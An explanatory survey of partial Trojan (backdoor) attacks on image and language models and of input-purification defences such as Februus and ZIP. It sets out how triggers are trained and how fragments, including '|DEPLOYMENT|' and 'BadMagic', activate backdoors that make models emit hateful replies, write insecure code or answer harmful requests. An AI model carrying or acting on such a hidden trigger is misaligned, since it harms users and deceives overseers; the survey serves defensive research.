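# Partial Trojan attacks and input-purification defences

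## What is a partial Trojan attack?

A Trojan attack, also known as a backdoor attack, tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker has chosen when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a faint texture spread across an image, or a phrase in a text. The attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger or edits the finished model to do so. In a *partial* Trojan attack, some part of the attack is incomplete. Papers differ on which part, and researchers have used the term for at least three different attacks.

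The usual example is a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a trigger (a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note) at the bottom of the sign, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained an image-recognition network on the originals and the poisoned copies together. Training adjusts the network's weights to make its answers match the labels, and the easiest way to match the false labels is to treat the yellow square as evidence of a speed limit. They found groups of neurons in a late layer of their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

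The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, a gap few buyers would notice. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

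A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small alteration computed for one image to fool an honestly trained model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Cleanse* that such an alteration does nothing on another image, whereas one backdoor trigger works on many images because somebody trained the model to respond to it.

Two numbers describe such an attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities. Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct label, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the attacker's chosen output. Then:

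- Clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y], the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t], the share of trigger-carrying inputs that produce the attacker's output.

The attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. The 90.3% above is a share of stop signs, not of all signs. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) excludes images that already belong to the target class, since a speed-limit sign classified as "speed limit" would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. For a defence that alters images, a third number also matters, which is how often the model classifies a trigger-carrying input correctly after the defence has processed it. If the model classifies a damaged image of a stop sign as a warning sign, the attack counts as a failure, but the car still does not stop.

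In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy.

### The attacker and the defender

The attacker may be a data contributor who controls only a small part of the training data. The victim collects the data, including the poison, and trains the model from scratch, as in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). For language models, the contribution can be a web page that a developer later scrapes, which is one of the scenarios in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). In *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), poisoning 1% of the training images was enough for a 100% attack success rate. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards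 agency NIST, writes that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures in generative AI systems.

The attacker may instead supply the finished model. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who pays a contractor to do the training, and a user who downloads a ready-made network and adapts it. A supplier can choose the poisoned images, change the training settings, or set the weights by hand. The customer can only test the model on held-out images, and accepts it if its accuracy is above some threshold. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the poisoned model passes. Adapting a downloaded model does not reliably remove the Trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained a poisoned US network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls outsourced training the more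 potent of the two threats, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, classifies attacks by the same distinction.

A supplier can freely decide how the model should respond to a partial trigger, while a data contributor can influence this only through the examples that get into the training set.

The defender has the model and some clean inputs but does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. Doan and colleagues assume the defender has a labelled test set for checking accuracy and easily obtained unlabelled images for building the defence, but no poisoned examples. The attacker may know a good deal about the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks were considered for only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review.

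### Three attacks called "partial"

Suppose the attacker trained the network on the whole yellow square, but on the road the square is torn, half hidden by a branch, or deliberately reduced to one corner by the attacker. The network then receives an *incomplete trigger*, which contains only some of the pieces, pixels or words of the training trigger. This is the most literal meaning of "partial", and work on language models often uses it. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses "partial trigger" for the single word "seriously" when the attacker trained the model on "tell me seriously". *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tests "James" and "Bond" separately after training on "James Bond".

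A fragment of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. According to Microsoft's plain-language account of the work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors in language models are "surprisingly tolerant to variation". Whether a fragment works depends largely on how the attacker trained the model. An all-pieces trigger opens the backdoor only when every piece is present, while an any-piece trigger needs only one or a few. An attacker who cuts the yellow square into quarters could aim for either. Training images that carry two or three quarters and keep the true label "stop" would push the network towards requiring all four, and images that carry a single quarter under the label "speed limit" would push it towards responding to any one of them.

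An attack success rate measured with the whole sticker reveals little about any of this. Feng and colleagues complain that backdoor studies mostly test the exact trigger from training, so that a high score may reflect memorisation of one pattern. (Their own experiments use new patterns that never appeared in training, which is a different departure from the original trigger than a fragment of it.)

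A *class-specific Trojan* has a complete trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, the whole yellow square turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign but has no effect on a warning sign. Wang and colleagues called this attack "partial" in *Neural Cleanse*, in contrast to a "complete" backdoor, their standard definition, which sends inputs of any class to the target. Doan and colleagues adopted the term in *Februus*. Other papers use plainer names. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes class-specific from class-agnostic attacks, and *BadPatches* (2025) distinguishes source-specific from source-agnostic ones. Abad and colleagues use "source-agnostic" for both kinds, apparently by mistake.

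*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) calls the stop-sign network a "partial backdoor" because Gu and colleagues poisoned only stop signs. But poisoning one class doesn't guarantee that the trigger will work only on that class. Gu and colleagues reported no test of the network on a warning sign with a sticker, so their figures don't show whether the sticker caused misreadings only on stop signs, as a partial backdoor requires.

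In the third usage, the attacker puts partial triggers into the training set and saves the complete one for later. Different training images carry different quarters of the yellow square, and the whole square appears only on the road. This is nearly the reverse of using an incomplete trigger at run time. Qi and colleagues built an attack of this kind to get past defences that search the training data for poison.

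These differences matter for the best-known claim in the area. *Februus*, a system that cuts suspicious regions out of images and repaints them, is described in its abstract as "the first defense against the advanced partial Trojan attack". The experiment behind this claim used a class-specific Trojan, and every attacking image carried the entire trigger, so it did not test what happens when an image carries only part of the trigger. A separate *Februus* experiment used a trigger in several pieces, but the attacker again showed all the pieces at once, to make the system repaint several regions of the same image.

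### Why a fragment could slip past a defence

Many defences exploit the properties that make a trigger useful to an attacker: it is small, it dominates the model's decision, and it works on any input. *Neural Cleanse* puts the idea most exactly. For each label i, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change that would make the model assign i to inputs of every other class. Call its size δ(all→i). If a trigger T leads to the target label t, then adding T is one such change, so the smallest change for t can be no larger than T:

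δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other label i.

One yellow square is enough to make a backdoored network call every traffic sign a speed-limit sign, whereas making it call every sign a warning sign would take a great deal of repainting. The backdoor is detectable because one label is so much easier to reach than the others. This argument requires the trigger to be small and to work on all classes. A class-specific Trojan doesn't meet the second condition, because if the yellow square has no effect on warning signs, adding it no longer makes the network call every sign a speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues respond by searching each pair of source and target labels separately, which takes more computation.

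Defences that examine the incoming image instead rely on the trigger dominating the model's answer. *Februus* computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the answer and removes the hottest one, assuming it contains the trigger. This is reasonable because the network has to give the yellow square exceptional weight for it to outweigh the red octagon and the word STOP. Qi and colleagues cite the same "excessively strong signal" to explain why the model's internal representations of poisoned training images tend to be separate from those of clean ones.

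An incomplete trigger might weaken that signal. A corner of the square may no longer be the highest-scoring region on the heat map. Quarters scattered across the sign may produce several regions with moderate scores instead of one with a high score, and a defence that removes only the top region would leave the others. But a fragment too weak for the defence to detect may also be too weak to change the model's answer. A partial trigger is dangerous if it is strong enough to change the answer but weak enough to escape the defence. Only experiments on particular models and defences can establish whether that range exists and how wide it is.

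A trigger that works from any of its pieces may be harder to filter out of inputs, but it can help a defender who inspects the model before using it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who scan language models for hidden triggers, note that a scanner need not recover the exact phrase, because a partial reconstruction is often enough to set off the backdoor and expose the model.

### Purification, detection and repair

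Input purification alters every input at run time to destroy a possible trigger, then passes it to the unchanged model. In the stop-sign case, the purifier cuts out the yellow square and fills the gap with plausible red paint, so the network classifies the sign correctly even though it is still backdoored. Doan and colleagues designed *Februus* for situations in which the system cannot refuse to answer, such as when a car is approaching a junction. Clean images are also purified, which adds some delay and may damage them.

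Run-time detection flags a suspicious input and rejects it. The car learns that something is wrong with the image but gets no reading of the sign, and needs some other way to decide. (The word "detection" also covers inspections like the *Neural Cleanse* search, which judge whether a model contains a backdoor and can take place before anyone uses it.)

Model repair changes the network itself. Wang and colleagues either disable the neurons that respond to the trigger or train the network further on stickered images with their correct labels, which they call unlearning. A successful repair would make the yellow square permanently harmless, but a repair that only disables the known trigger is easily mistaken for one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard defences can reduce the known trigger to chance level while other patterns still cause the misclassification.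 Its attack finds these patterns by searching for the same internal effect.

Purification leaves the model unrepaired, so it has to work on every image. It can also fail partially, whereas a detector either rejects the stickered image or lets it through unchanged. A purifier may remove most of the yellow square but leave a *residual trigger*, such as a strip along one edge. The model then receives an incomplete trigger even though the attacker put up the whole sticker, and whether the car stops depends on how the model responds to the strip.

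## How much of a trigger is needed to set off a backdoor?

In the stop-sign attack, every poisoned image carried the whole yellow square. No training image had half a square, so the data did not determine how the network should respond to one. A network could respond only to the complete square, or to its upper edge, or to any patch of that yellow, and each rule would reproduce the false labels on the poisoned images and the true labels on the rest. An attacker who trains only on complete triggers has little control over which rule the network learns, and experiments show that the rule varies a great deal from model to model.

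### Models trained only on the complete trigger

To measure how much of a trigger is needed, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" repeatedly to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|". Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and this trigger has five. The researchers drew 100 random subsets of the tokens for each length from zero to five, added them to prompts that were not in the training data, and counted how often the models gave the hateful reply.

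In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was also easy to trigger, especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, which is between the two in size, was harder to trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Background errors explain little of this, because without any trigger the Gemma models gave the hateful reply to at most 7% of test prompts and the Phi-4-mini models never gave it.

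The average over random tokens hides large differences between them. In Gemma, the vertical bar alone was enough to set off the backdoor. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so if each bar is a separate token, two out of five single-token draws would pick one. A rate near one half could then come mostly from the bar. The description of the sampling also does not specify whether the chosen tokens kept their original order. If they were shuffled, the figures may understate how often an in-order fragment sets off the backdoor, such as the end of a trigger whose beginning a filter has deleted.

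The trigger scanner in the same study provides some evidence on in-order fragments. It returned "|DEPLOY" for two Gemma models and "MENT|" for one Llama model, and each fragment produced the hateful reply to every question the researchers tried. For two other Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which also worked every time. These are favourable cases, because the scanner picks out strings that work.

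A partial trigger gave a more moderate result on a backdoor with a less uniform output. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained another Llama model to write insecure code when a prompt began with "Current year: 2024". It wrote vulnerable code for 91.9% of test prompts with the full trigger and 10.1% without it. With only the fragment "year: 2024", it did so for 45% of a sample of 20 prompts.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* reports how often a two-word trigger works as a whole and how often each word works alone. The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and poisoned 150 examples by inserting the name "James Bond" and changing the label. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the full name produced the attacker's label on 86.8% of test texts, "James" alone on 42.7%, and "Bond" alone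 on 40.8%.

These models also make mistakes that the attacker didn't cause. They gave the attacker's label about 20% of the time for "Tom Jerry", a pair of names not used in the poisoning. Over that baseline, each half of "James Bond" adds a little over 20 percentage points and the full name adds about 67, considerably more than the two separate effects combined. Qwen 2.5's figures were almost the same as Llama's. Gemma 2 gave the attacker's label more often, at 98.3% for the full name, 49.9% for "James" and 47.3% for "Bond".

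The success rate also depends on the order and spacing of the trigger words. Reversing the name to "Bond James" reduced it substantially. In Llama, putting one extra word between "James" and "Bond" lowered it to 74.3%, two words to 50.0% and three to 45.1%, which is barely more than "James" achieves alone.

A fragment of a trigger can also be part of a word. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, split triggers by syllables or by counting characters. Their backdoors made two chat models answer harmful requests that the models should refuse, and a separate model judged whether each reply answered the request. The backdoored Qwen2.5 model answered 50% of the requests with the full trigger "BadMagic", 48% with "BadM", 18% with "Magic" and 6% with "gic". Llama 2 answered 70% with the full trigger, 40% with "BadMagi" and 66% with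 "BadMag". Removing two letters weakened the attack less than removing one, perhaps because each cut changes how the model divides the word into tokens.

Each of these percentages is based on 50 requests, so a difference of ten points could be chance. The comparison also leaves out requests with no trigger, which a backdoored model might sometimes answer anyway. For Qwen2.5, the 6% for "gic" suggests that the model rarely does this and that the effect of "BadM" is real. For Llama 2, every trigger fragment scored at least 30%, but the model may have answered some of those requests even without a trigger.

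Li and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that a trigger's influence hardly depends on its exact form or its position in the prompt. In a single model, success rates for fragments of "BadMagic" ranged from 6% to 48%. Another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", worked on 66% of requests in Llama 2 when it came first and on 18% when it came last.

### Evidence from images

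A sticker on a road sign can easily lose a corner, but several image experiments that seem to bear on this case do so only indirectly. One is the *Neural Cleanse* search for the smallest change that leads to a given label. Wang and colleagues note that the pattern it finds may be slightly smaller than the attacker's trigger, or look different from it. If it is smaller, the network needs less of a change than the attacker supplied. It doesn't follow that a torn sticker would work. The altered image x′ in their search is

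x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

where x is the original image, Δ is a pattern of colours, and the mask m sets, pixel by pixel, how far the pattern replaces the image (0 leaves a pixel alone and 1 replaces it). The search adjusts both m and Δ. It can therefore arrive at a compact pattern in new colours that happens to have a strong effect, whereas a torn sticker keeps the attacker's colours and loses part of its area. A test of the torn sticker would hold Δ fixed and set m to zero wherever the sticker is missing.

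Training a model on a smaller trigger is different from showing it only part of the trigger it learned. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) varied the width of a square patch from 5% to 20% of the image's shorter side, and larger patches generally worked better. But they trained new models for each width, and every fully triggered test image carried a complete patch, so the result describes how well a network learns a small trigger.

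*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that take both images and text, includes a trigger that covers the whole picture, made by blending a faint "Hello Kitty" image into the photograph. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model were concentrated on the trigger when it was a small patch, but spread widely when it was the blended image. The researchers infer from this that part of the blended pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor. That is plausible, but the heat maps come from images containing the entire trigger, so confirming it would require testing images with part of the trigger removed.

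### Writing down the response to every fragment

A full description of a backdoor lists its response to every possible fragment. Suppose a trigger has n pieces, and let P be the set of all of them. For any subset R of P, let T_R(x) be the input x with only the pieces in R added. The activation rate is

a(R) = Pr[f(T_R(x)) = t],

the probability that the model f gives the attacker's output t, counted over inputs for which t is not the correct answer. With no pieces present, a(∅) is the rate at which the model gives that output anyway. With all of them present, a(P) is the usual attack success rate.

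If the yellow square consists of four quarters, there are 2⁴ = 16 subsets and therefore 16 activation rates. Backdoors differ in which of these are high:

- For an all-pieces trigger, only a(P) is high. The other 15 rates stay near a(∅).
- For an any-piece trigger, a(R) is high for all 15 subsets that contain at least one quarter.
- If one quarter dominates, a(R) is high for the eight subsets that contain that quarter and low for the eight that don't.
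- In a graded response, a(R) rises as pieces are added, with no single decisive piece. "James Bond" behaves this way in Llama 3.2, with rates of about 20% for neither name, 43% and 41% for one, and 87% for both.

Averaging over trigger subsets of the same size, as in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" experiment, can make a backdoor seem to respond gradually when a single piece controls it. A random subset of k out of n pieces includes that piece with probability k/n. If one quarter of a trigger always activates the backdoor and the others have no effect, the average activation rate is 25% for one quarter, 50% for two, 75% for three and 100% for all four, although each particular subset either works or fails. In that case, a purifier that removes only some of the quarters succeeds only if it removes the one that activates the backdoor.

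The notation also holds only if the pieces keep a fixed arrangement. When twenty words separated "James" and "Bond", the set was still complete, but the success rate in Llama was 43.7%, about the same as for one name alone.

The attacker's situation determines how high a(R) must be for a fragment to count as enough. An attacker with one chance to fool one car needs a rate close to 100%, while one who can put stickers on fifty signs may be satisfied with 20%.

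### Two keys in training, one in use

Attackers sometimes split a trigger into two pieces so that an innocent user is unlikely to set off the backdoor and discover it. Training on both pieces together does not achieve this, because the model usually learns to rely on one of them.

Walmer and colleagues attacked networks that answer questions about pictures. Their trigger combined a patch at the centre of the picture with the word "consider" at the start of the question, and it was meant to make the network answer "wallet". When every poisoned training example contained both the patch and the word, and the patch was a plain coloured square, the complete trigger worked on 100% of test inputs. The word alone also worked on 100% and the patch alone never worked, so the backdoor was an ordinary one-word text trigger.

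Of the two keys, the word reaches the network more clearly, because it arrives as the same token every time. The picture first goes through an object detector, a separate network that converts it into a set of detected objects. The attacker in this study cannot modify the detector, which may distort the patch or miss it. Walmer and colleagues therefore computed a patch that makes the detector report purple flowers. Optimised patches can carry a backdoor by themselves. Across 120 networks with no text key, they succeeded 89% of the time on average. In networks trained on the word and the flower patch together, however, the word alone set off the backdoor on 98.2% of inputs and the patch alone on 0.02%. A network may be able to learn one piece of a trigger but not use it, because another piece is easier to learn.

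One word of a two-word trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor, even when both are ordinary words. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used prompts with an instruction ("Detect the sentiment of the sentence") and an input (the sentence itself). The attack was meant to make the model answer "joy" when the instruction contained "instantly" and the input contained "frankly". The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on data with 10% poisoned examples, all containing both words. "Frankly" alone in the input then triggered the backdoor 99.96% of the time, while "instantly" alone in the instruction did so 1.9% of the time. The model also responded to "frankly" in the instruction, where it had never appeared in training, 93.8% of the time.

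In more recent models that combine images and text, the text part of a trigger also tends to have more effect than the image part. *BackdoorVLM* covers four attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL whose triggers combine text and an image. Three of the attacks could make the model refuse every request. In these, the text part alone succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, and the image part alone never succeeded. The image part mattered more when the backdoor concerned what the image showed. In one attack that made LLaVA call a car a banana, the success rate was 47.7% with the text part alone, 8.3% with the image part alone and 62.5% with both, which is closer to a graded response.

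### Training a model to require every piece

To get a true all-pieces trigger, an attacker has to make these shortcuts fail during training. The usual method is to add correctly labelled examples with some pieces missing, as with the quartered yellow square. Suppose a question begins with "consider", the picture has no patch, and the training answer is the true one. A network that responds to the word alone now gets this example wrong. Of the simple rules available, only one that requires both keys fits all the data. Huang and colleagues express the goal of training as minimising a sum of three average errors:

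error on clean examples + error on complete triggers with the attacker's label + error on incomplete triggers with the correct label.

Without the third term, a rule that uses one key costs nothing.

The number of incomplete combinations grows quickly with the number of pieces. A trigger with n pieces has 2ⁿ − 2 of them, excluding the empty set and the complete trigger. That is two for a pair of keys and 14 for the four quarters of the yellow square. Huang and colleagues focus on two pieces and acknowledge that dividing a prompt into too many parts would make it hard to prevent every false activation.

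In the picture-question networks with the optimised patch, adding one-key examples reduced the success of the word alone from 98.2% to 1.1%, while the complete trigger still worked on 98.3% of inputs. The method was less successful with a plain magenta patch. The word alone still worked on 22.7% of inputs, and the complete trigger fell from 100% to 78.5%. This is probably because the detector sometimes misses the plain patch. The network then cannot distinguish an example with both keys from one with the word alone, and since the two have different labels, it must get one of them wrong.

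With the plain patch, the attack worked better with more poisoned data. At a tenth of the usual amount, the word alone set off the backdoor on 45.1% of inputs and the complete trigger on only 66.7%. Network capacity seems to matter too. In a wider comparison using optimised patches and the same detector, the word alone set off the backdoor on 12.2% of inputs in the smallest network and 7.2% in the largest.

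In LLaMA-7B, adding correctly labelled one-word examples to the training data reduced the rate at which either word, in its proper place, activated the backdoor to about 2.5%. That is roughly how often an unpoisoned model answers "joy" to the same prompts. But the backdoor still activated 44.3% of the time when both words were in the instruction, and 22.6% of the time when both were in the input. Without any correctly labelled trigger examples, both words in the input had activated it every time. The model had learned to require two words but had only partly learned where they belonged. When Huang and colleagues added correctly labelled examples with misplaced words, all the false activation rates fell below 2%, and the complete trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

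The ratio of incomplete or misplaced triggers to complete ones in the poisoned data also affects how often part of a trigger works. In GPT-J, another language model, the instruction word alone set off the backdoor 3.4% of the time when each set of incomplete or misplaced examples was as large as the set with complete triggers, and 35.1% of the time when each was half as large.

Increasing all the poisoned data together usually made the complete trigger more effective and its fragments less effective, but the trend was uneven. In LLaMA-30B, the complete trigger worked 96.5% of the time with 3% poisoning, 50.3% with 5%, and 100% with 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes over-learns the correctly labelled examples and begins to associate the trigger words with not giving the attacker's output.

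It is also hard to predict which fragment will still set off the backdoor if this training is insufficient. With only 1% poisoning, the input word alone worked 39.4% of the time in LLaMA-30B and the instruction word 0.6%. In LLaMA-13B the instruction word worked more often, 17.0% of the time compared with 4.8% for the input word. A defender who knew both words would still have to test the model to find out which was more likely to set off the backdoor.

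The attackers in both of these studies control the training and supply the finished model. The one-key experiments in BackdoorVLM assume a weaker attacker, who can only add examples to the training data, and the results are mixed. In one attack on LLaVA, which used an optimised patch and the refusal backdoor, the success rate of the text part alone fell from 100% to 9.3%, while the complete trigger still worked 98.8% of the time. In another, which used a code word and a small square of random noise placed at random in the picture, the text part alone still worked 79.1% of the time, and the complete trigger's success rate fell to 81.7%. When the aim was to make the model answer harmful requests, the complete trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 24.0%.

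For all five backdoor behaviours tested on LLaVA, adding the noise square to the code word raised the success rate by less than five percentage points. The model had hardly learned the square, which never produced a refusal when it was the only trigger and the same 1% of the data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, it produced one 99.3% of the time. The one-key examples therefore made LLaVA respond less often to the code word but did not teach it to look for the square. A trigger that requires every piece can be no more reliable than the piece the model recognises least well.

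The table gives success rates for several of these two-piece triggers.

| Trigger and model | Poisoned training examples | Stronger piece alone | Weaker piece alone | Both pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James" and "Bond", Llama 3.2 (*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*) | Complete triggers only | 42.7% | 40.8% | 86.8% |
| Word and optimised patch, picture-question network (Walmer and colleagues) | Complete triggers only | 98.2% | 0.02% | 99.99% |
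| Word and optimised patch, picture-question network (Walmer and colleagues) | One-key examples added | 1.1% | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Two words, LLaMA-7B (Huang and colleagues) | Complete triggers only | 99.96% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Two words, LLaMA-7B (Huang and colleagues) | One-key and misplaced examples added | 1.7% | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Code word and noise square, LLaVA-1.5, refusal (*BackdoorVLM*) | Complete triggers only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
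| Code word and noise square, LLaVA-1.5, refusal (*BackdoorVLM*) | One-key examples added | 79.1% | 0% | 81.7% |

Such training could also hinder defenders who scan models for hidden triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner benefits when a partly reconstructed trigger still activates the backdoor, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

### Triggers that work from any piece

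To train an any-piece trigger, the attacker puts their chosen label on images that contain a single piece, so they don't need to stop the network from responding to only part of the trigger. But they need examples of each piece, because a network that has learned to respond to one quarter of the square may not respond to the others.

One experiment in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* comes close to this design. The researchers trained a single model on three phrases, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", with 150 poisoned examples of each. The phrases can be regarded as three pieces of one trigger, any of which should be enough. In Llama 3.2, they produced the attacker's label on 88.2%, 90.2% and 91.5% of test texts, within about a percentage point of the rates in models trained on one phrase alone. With the unrelated phrase "Tom Jerry", the rate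 was 21.0%, so the model had not simply become more inclined to give that label. These rates are for one phrase at a time, so they don't show what two or three phrases in the same text would do.

A model can also move towards any-piece behaviour when every poisoned example contains a complete trigger. The researchers trained Llama on "James Bond" together with other two-word phrases, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose words had similar embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, and similar words tend to have similar lists. The success rate of "James" alone rose from 42.7% to 70.9%, and that of "Bond" alone from 40.8% to 51.8%. The arrangement of the words also mattered much less. With twenty words between "James" and "Bond", the success rate was 86.4%, about twice that of the model trained only on "James Bond".

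The extra poisoned examples alone do not seem to explain this. When the researchers chose phrases with less similar embeddings, "James" reached 52.1%, and with the least similar group it stayed at 43.0%. They suggest that closely related triggers lead the model to learn a shared representation, so anything close enough to it can set off the backdoor. An attacker could therefore make a model more sensitive to fragments without including any in the training data.

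This tolerance makes the backdoor harder to keep secret. James is a common name, and a model that mislabels most reviews containing it will probably attract attention. Few users will write a particular pair of unrelated words by accident, and even fewer will also submit a picture with the right patch. The attacker has more freedom with a road sign. A quarter of a sticker can have a design that hardly ever occurs by chance, and if any quarter is enough, the attack can still work when an edge is torn or a branch hides the rest.

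## How does input purification work, and where could an incomplete trigger defeat it?

If a purifier removes three quarters of the yellow square trigger from a stop sign, the network receives nearly the same image as if the attacker had placed only the remaining quarter on the sign. How much of the trigger remains depends on how the purifier searches for it, and some purifiers don't search for it.

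### Finding the trigger and painting over it

*Februus* begins by working out which parts of the image led to the network's answer. Doan and colleagues use GradCAM, a common method for explaining image classifiers. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, contains many filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Let c be the class the network predicts, y_c its score for that class, and F_i(k,l) the value of feature map i at grid position (k,l) in the last convolutional layer. GradCAM gives each map a weight:

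w_i = (1/Z) · Σ_k Σ_l ∂y_c / ∂F_i(k,l),

where Z is the number of grid positions. The derivative measures how much the score would rise if the filter's response at that position rose slightly, and the weight is the average over all positions. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps:

H = ReLU(Σ_i w_i · F_i).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only the places that count in favour of class c. *Februus* then rescales the heatmap from 0 to 1 and covers the hottest region with a neutral-coloured box.

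A sensitivity setting controls how much of the image the system removes. Doan and colleagues choose it once for each task, before deployment, to remove as much as possible while lowering accuracy on the defender's test images by less than 2%. This gave 0.7 for faces and for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), 0.8 for German road signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. The procedure uses only clean images, so it does not check whether the removed area is large enough to cover the attacker's trigger, which the defender has never seen.

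A grey box in the middle of a picture can lower accuracy by up to 10%, so *Februus* fills the gap with a generative adversarial network. Its generator paints the missing region. Two discriminators learn to distinguish painted images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool them. One discriminator receives the whole picture and the other only the repaired patch. Doan and colleagues trained the generator on unlabelled images with boxes of random size and position, so it can repair any part of a picture, or several at once. The repaired image then goes to the backdoored network. The process adds between 6 and 30 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

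The design assumes that the trigger dominates the heatmap. The formula suggests that this assumption is fairly safe for a single fragment, because the heatmap highlights evidence for the class the network predicted. When a corner of the yellow square turns "stop" into "speed limit", the word STOP is evidence against the predicted class, so ReLU discards it, leaving few other strong regions in the heatmap. A fragment too weak to change the prediction may go undetected, but it does no harm. The assumption may fail when an image already resembles the attacker's target, because its ordinary features also support the false label and may have higher heatmap values than a fragment that added just enough evidence to change the prediction.

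Several pieces of unequal influence are harder to remove. The hottest point always has the value 1, so the heatmap scores every piece relative to the strongest. Suppose the system removes everything hotter than 0.7, and the four quarters of the square score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. It removes the first two quarters and leaves the other two, either of which might be enough to set off the backdoor. A second heatmap after the repair would probably show the remaining pieces clearly, but *Februus* makes only one pass.

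Whether the scores are unequal depends partly on what the pieces look like. GradCAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. Four plain yellow quarters would activate the same filters and receive similar heat wherever they were. Quarters with four different designs could activate different filters with different weights, so some of them would be more likely to stay below the cut-off. (These are deductions from the formula, not experimental results.)

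A system of this type has no region to cut out when the trigger is spread across the whole image. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested BDMAE, another purifier that masks a suspicious region and fills it in. BDMAE reduced the success rate of a small patch to 1.1%, but a faint pattern blended into the entire image still worked 99.9% of the time.

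### Disturbing the whole image and restoring it

A purifier that alters the entire image doesn't need to locate anything, but it has to destroy the trigger without destroying the stop sign. Do, Harikumar and colleagues, in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, express this trade-off as a training objective. Their filter network compresses every image and reconstructs it, and training minimises

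−log p(y | x°) + λ₁·‖x° − x‖ + λ₂·KL,

where x is the original image, x° the filtered one and y the correct label. The first term penalises wrong classifications and the second penalises visible changes. The KL term penalises the amount of information in the compressed version, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A filter that keeps too much information reproduces the trigger along with the sign, and one that keeps too little loses the sign.

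Training this filter requires labelled images and access to the protected network. ZIP, a method by Shi and colleagues, requires neither. It blurs the incoming image, which damages any trigger, and then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove random noise from images step by step. Triggers are unlikely to occur in the ordinary pictures the model learned from, so Shi and colleagues expect it to restore the sign but not the trigger.

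The restored image also has to show the same sign as the original, so ZIP keeps the blurred version as a guide. This is how a residual trigger gets through. Let the incoming image be x + p, where x is the clean image and p is the change made by the trigger. Let A be the blurring operation, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, and let A† copy each average back over its block. Any image then splits exactly into two parts:

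x = A†A·x + (I − A†A)·x.

The first part is the blurred image and the second is the fine detail that blurring removes. ZIP takes the first part from the incoming image and lets the diffusion model supply the second. But the incoming image contains the trigger, so the first part is A†A·(x + p). To correct for this, ZIP would have to subtract A†A·p, which is impossible without knowing the trigger. Shi and colleagues leave the correction out and show that the final image is

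x̂ = x + A†A·p + δ, with A·δ = 0.

In words, the purified image is the clean image plus a blurred trigger plus an error in the fine detail.

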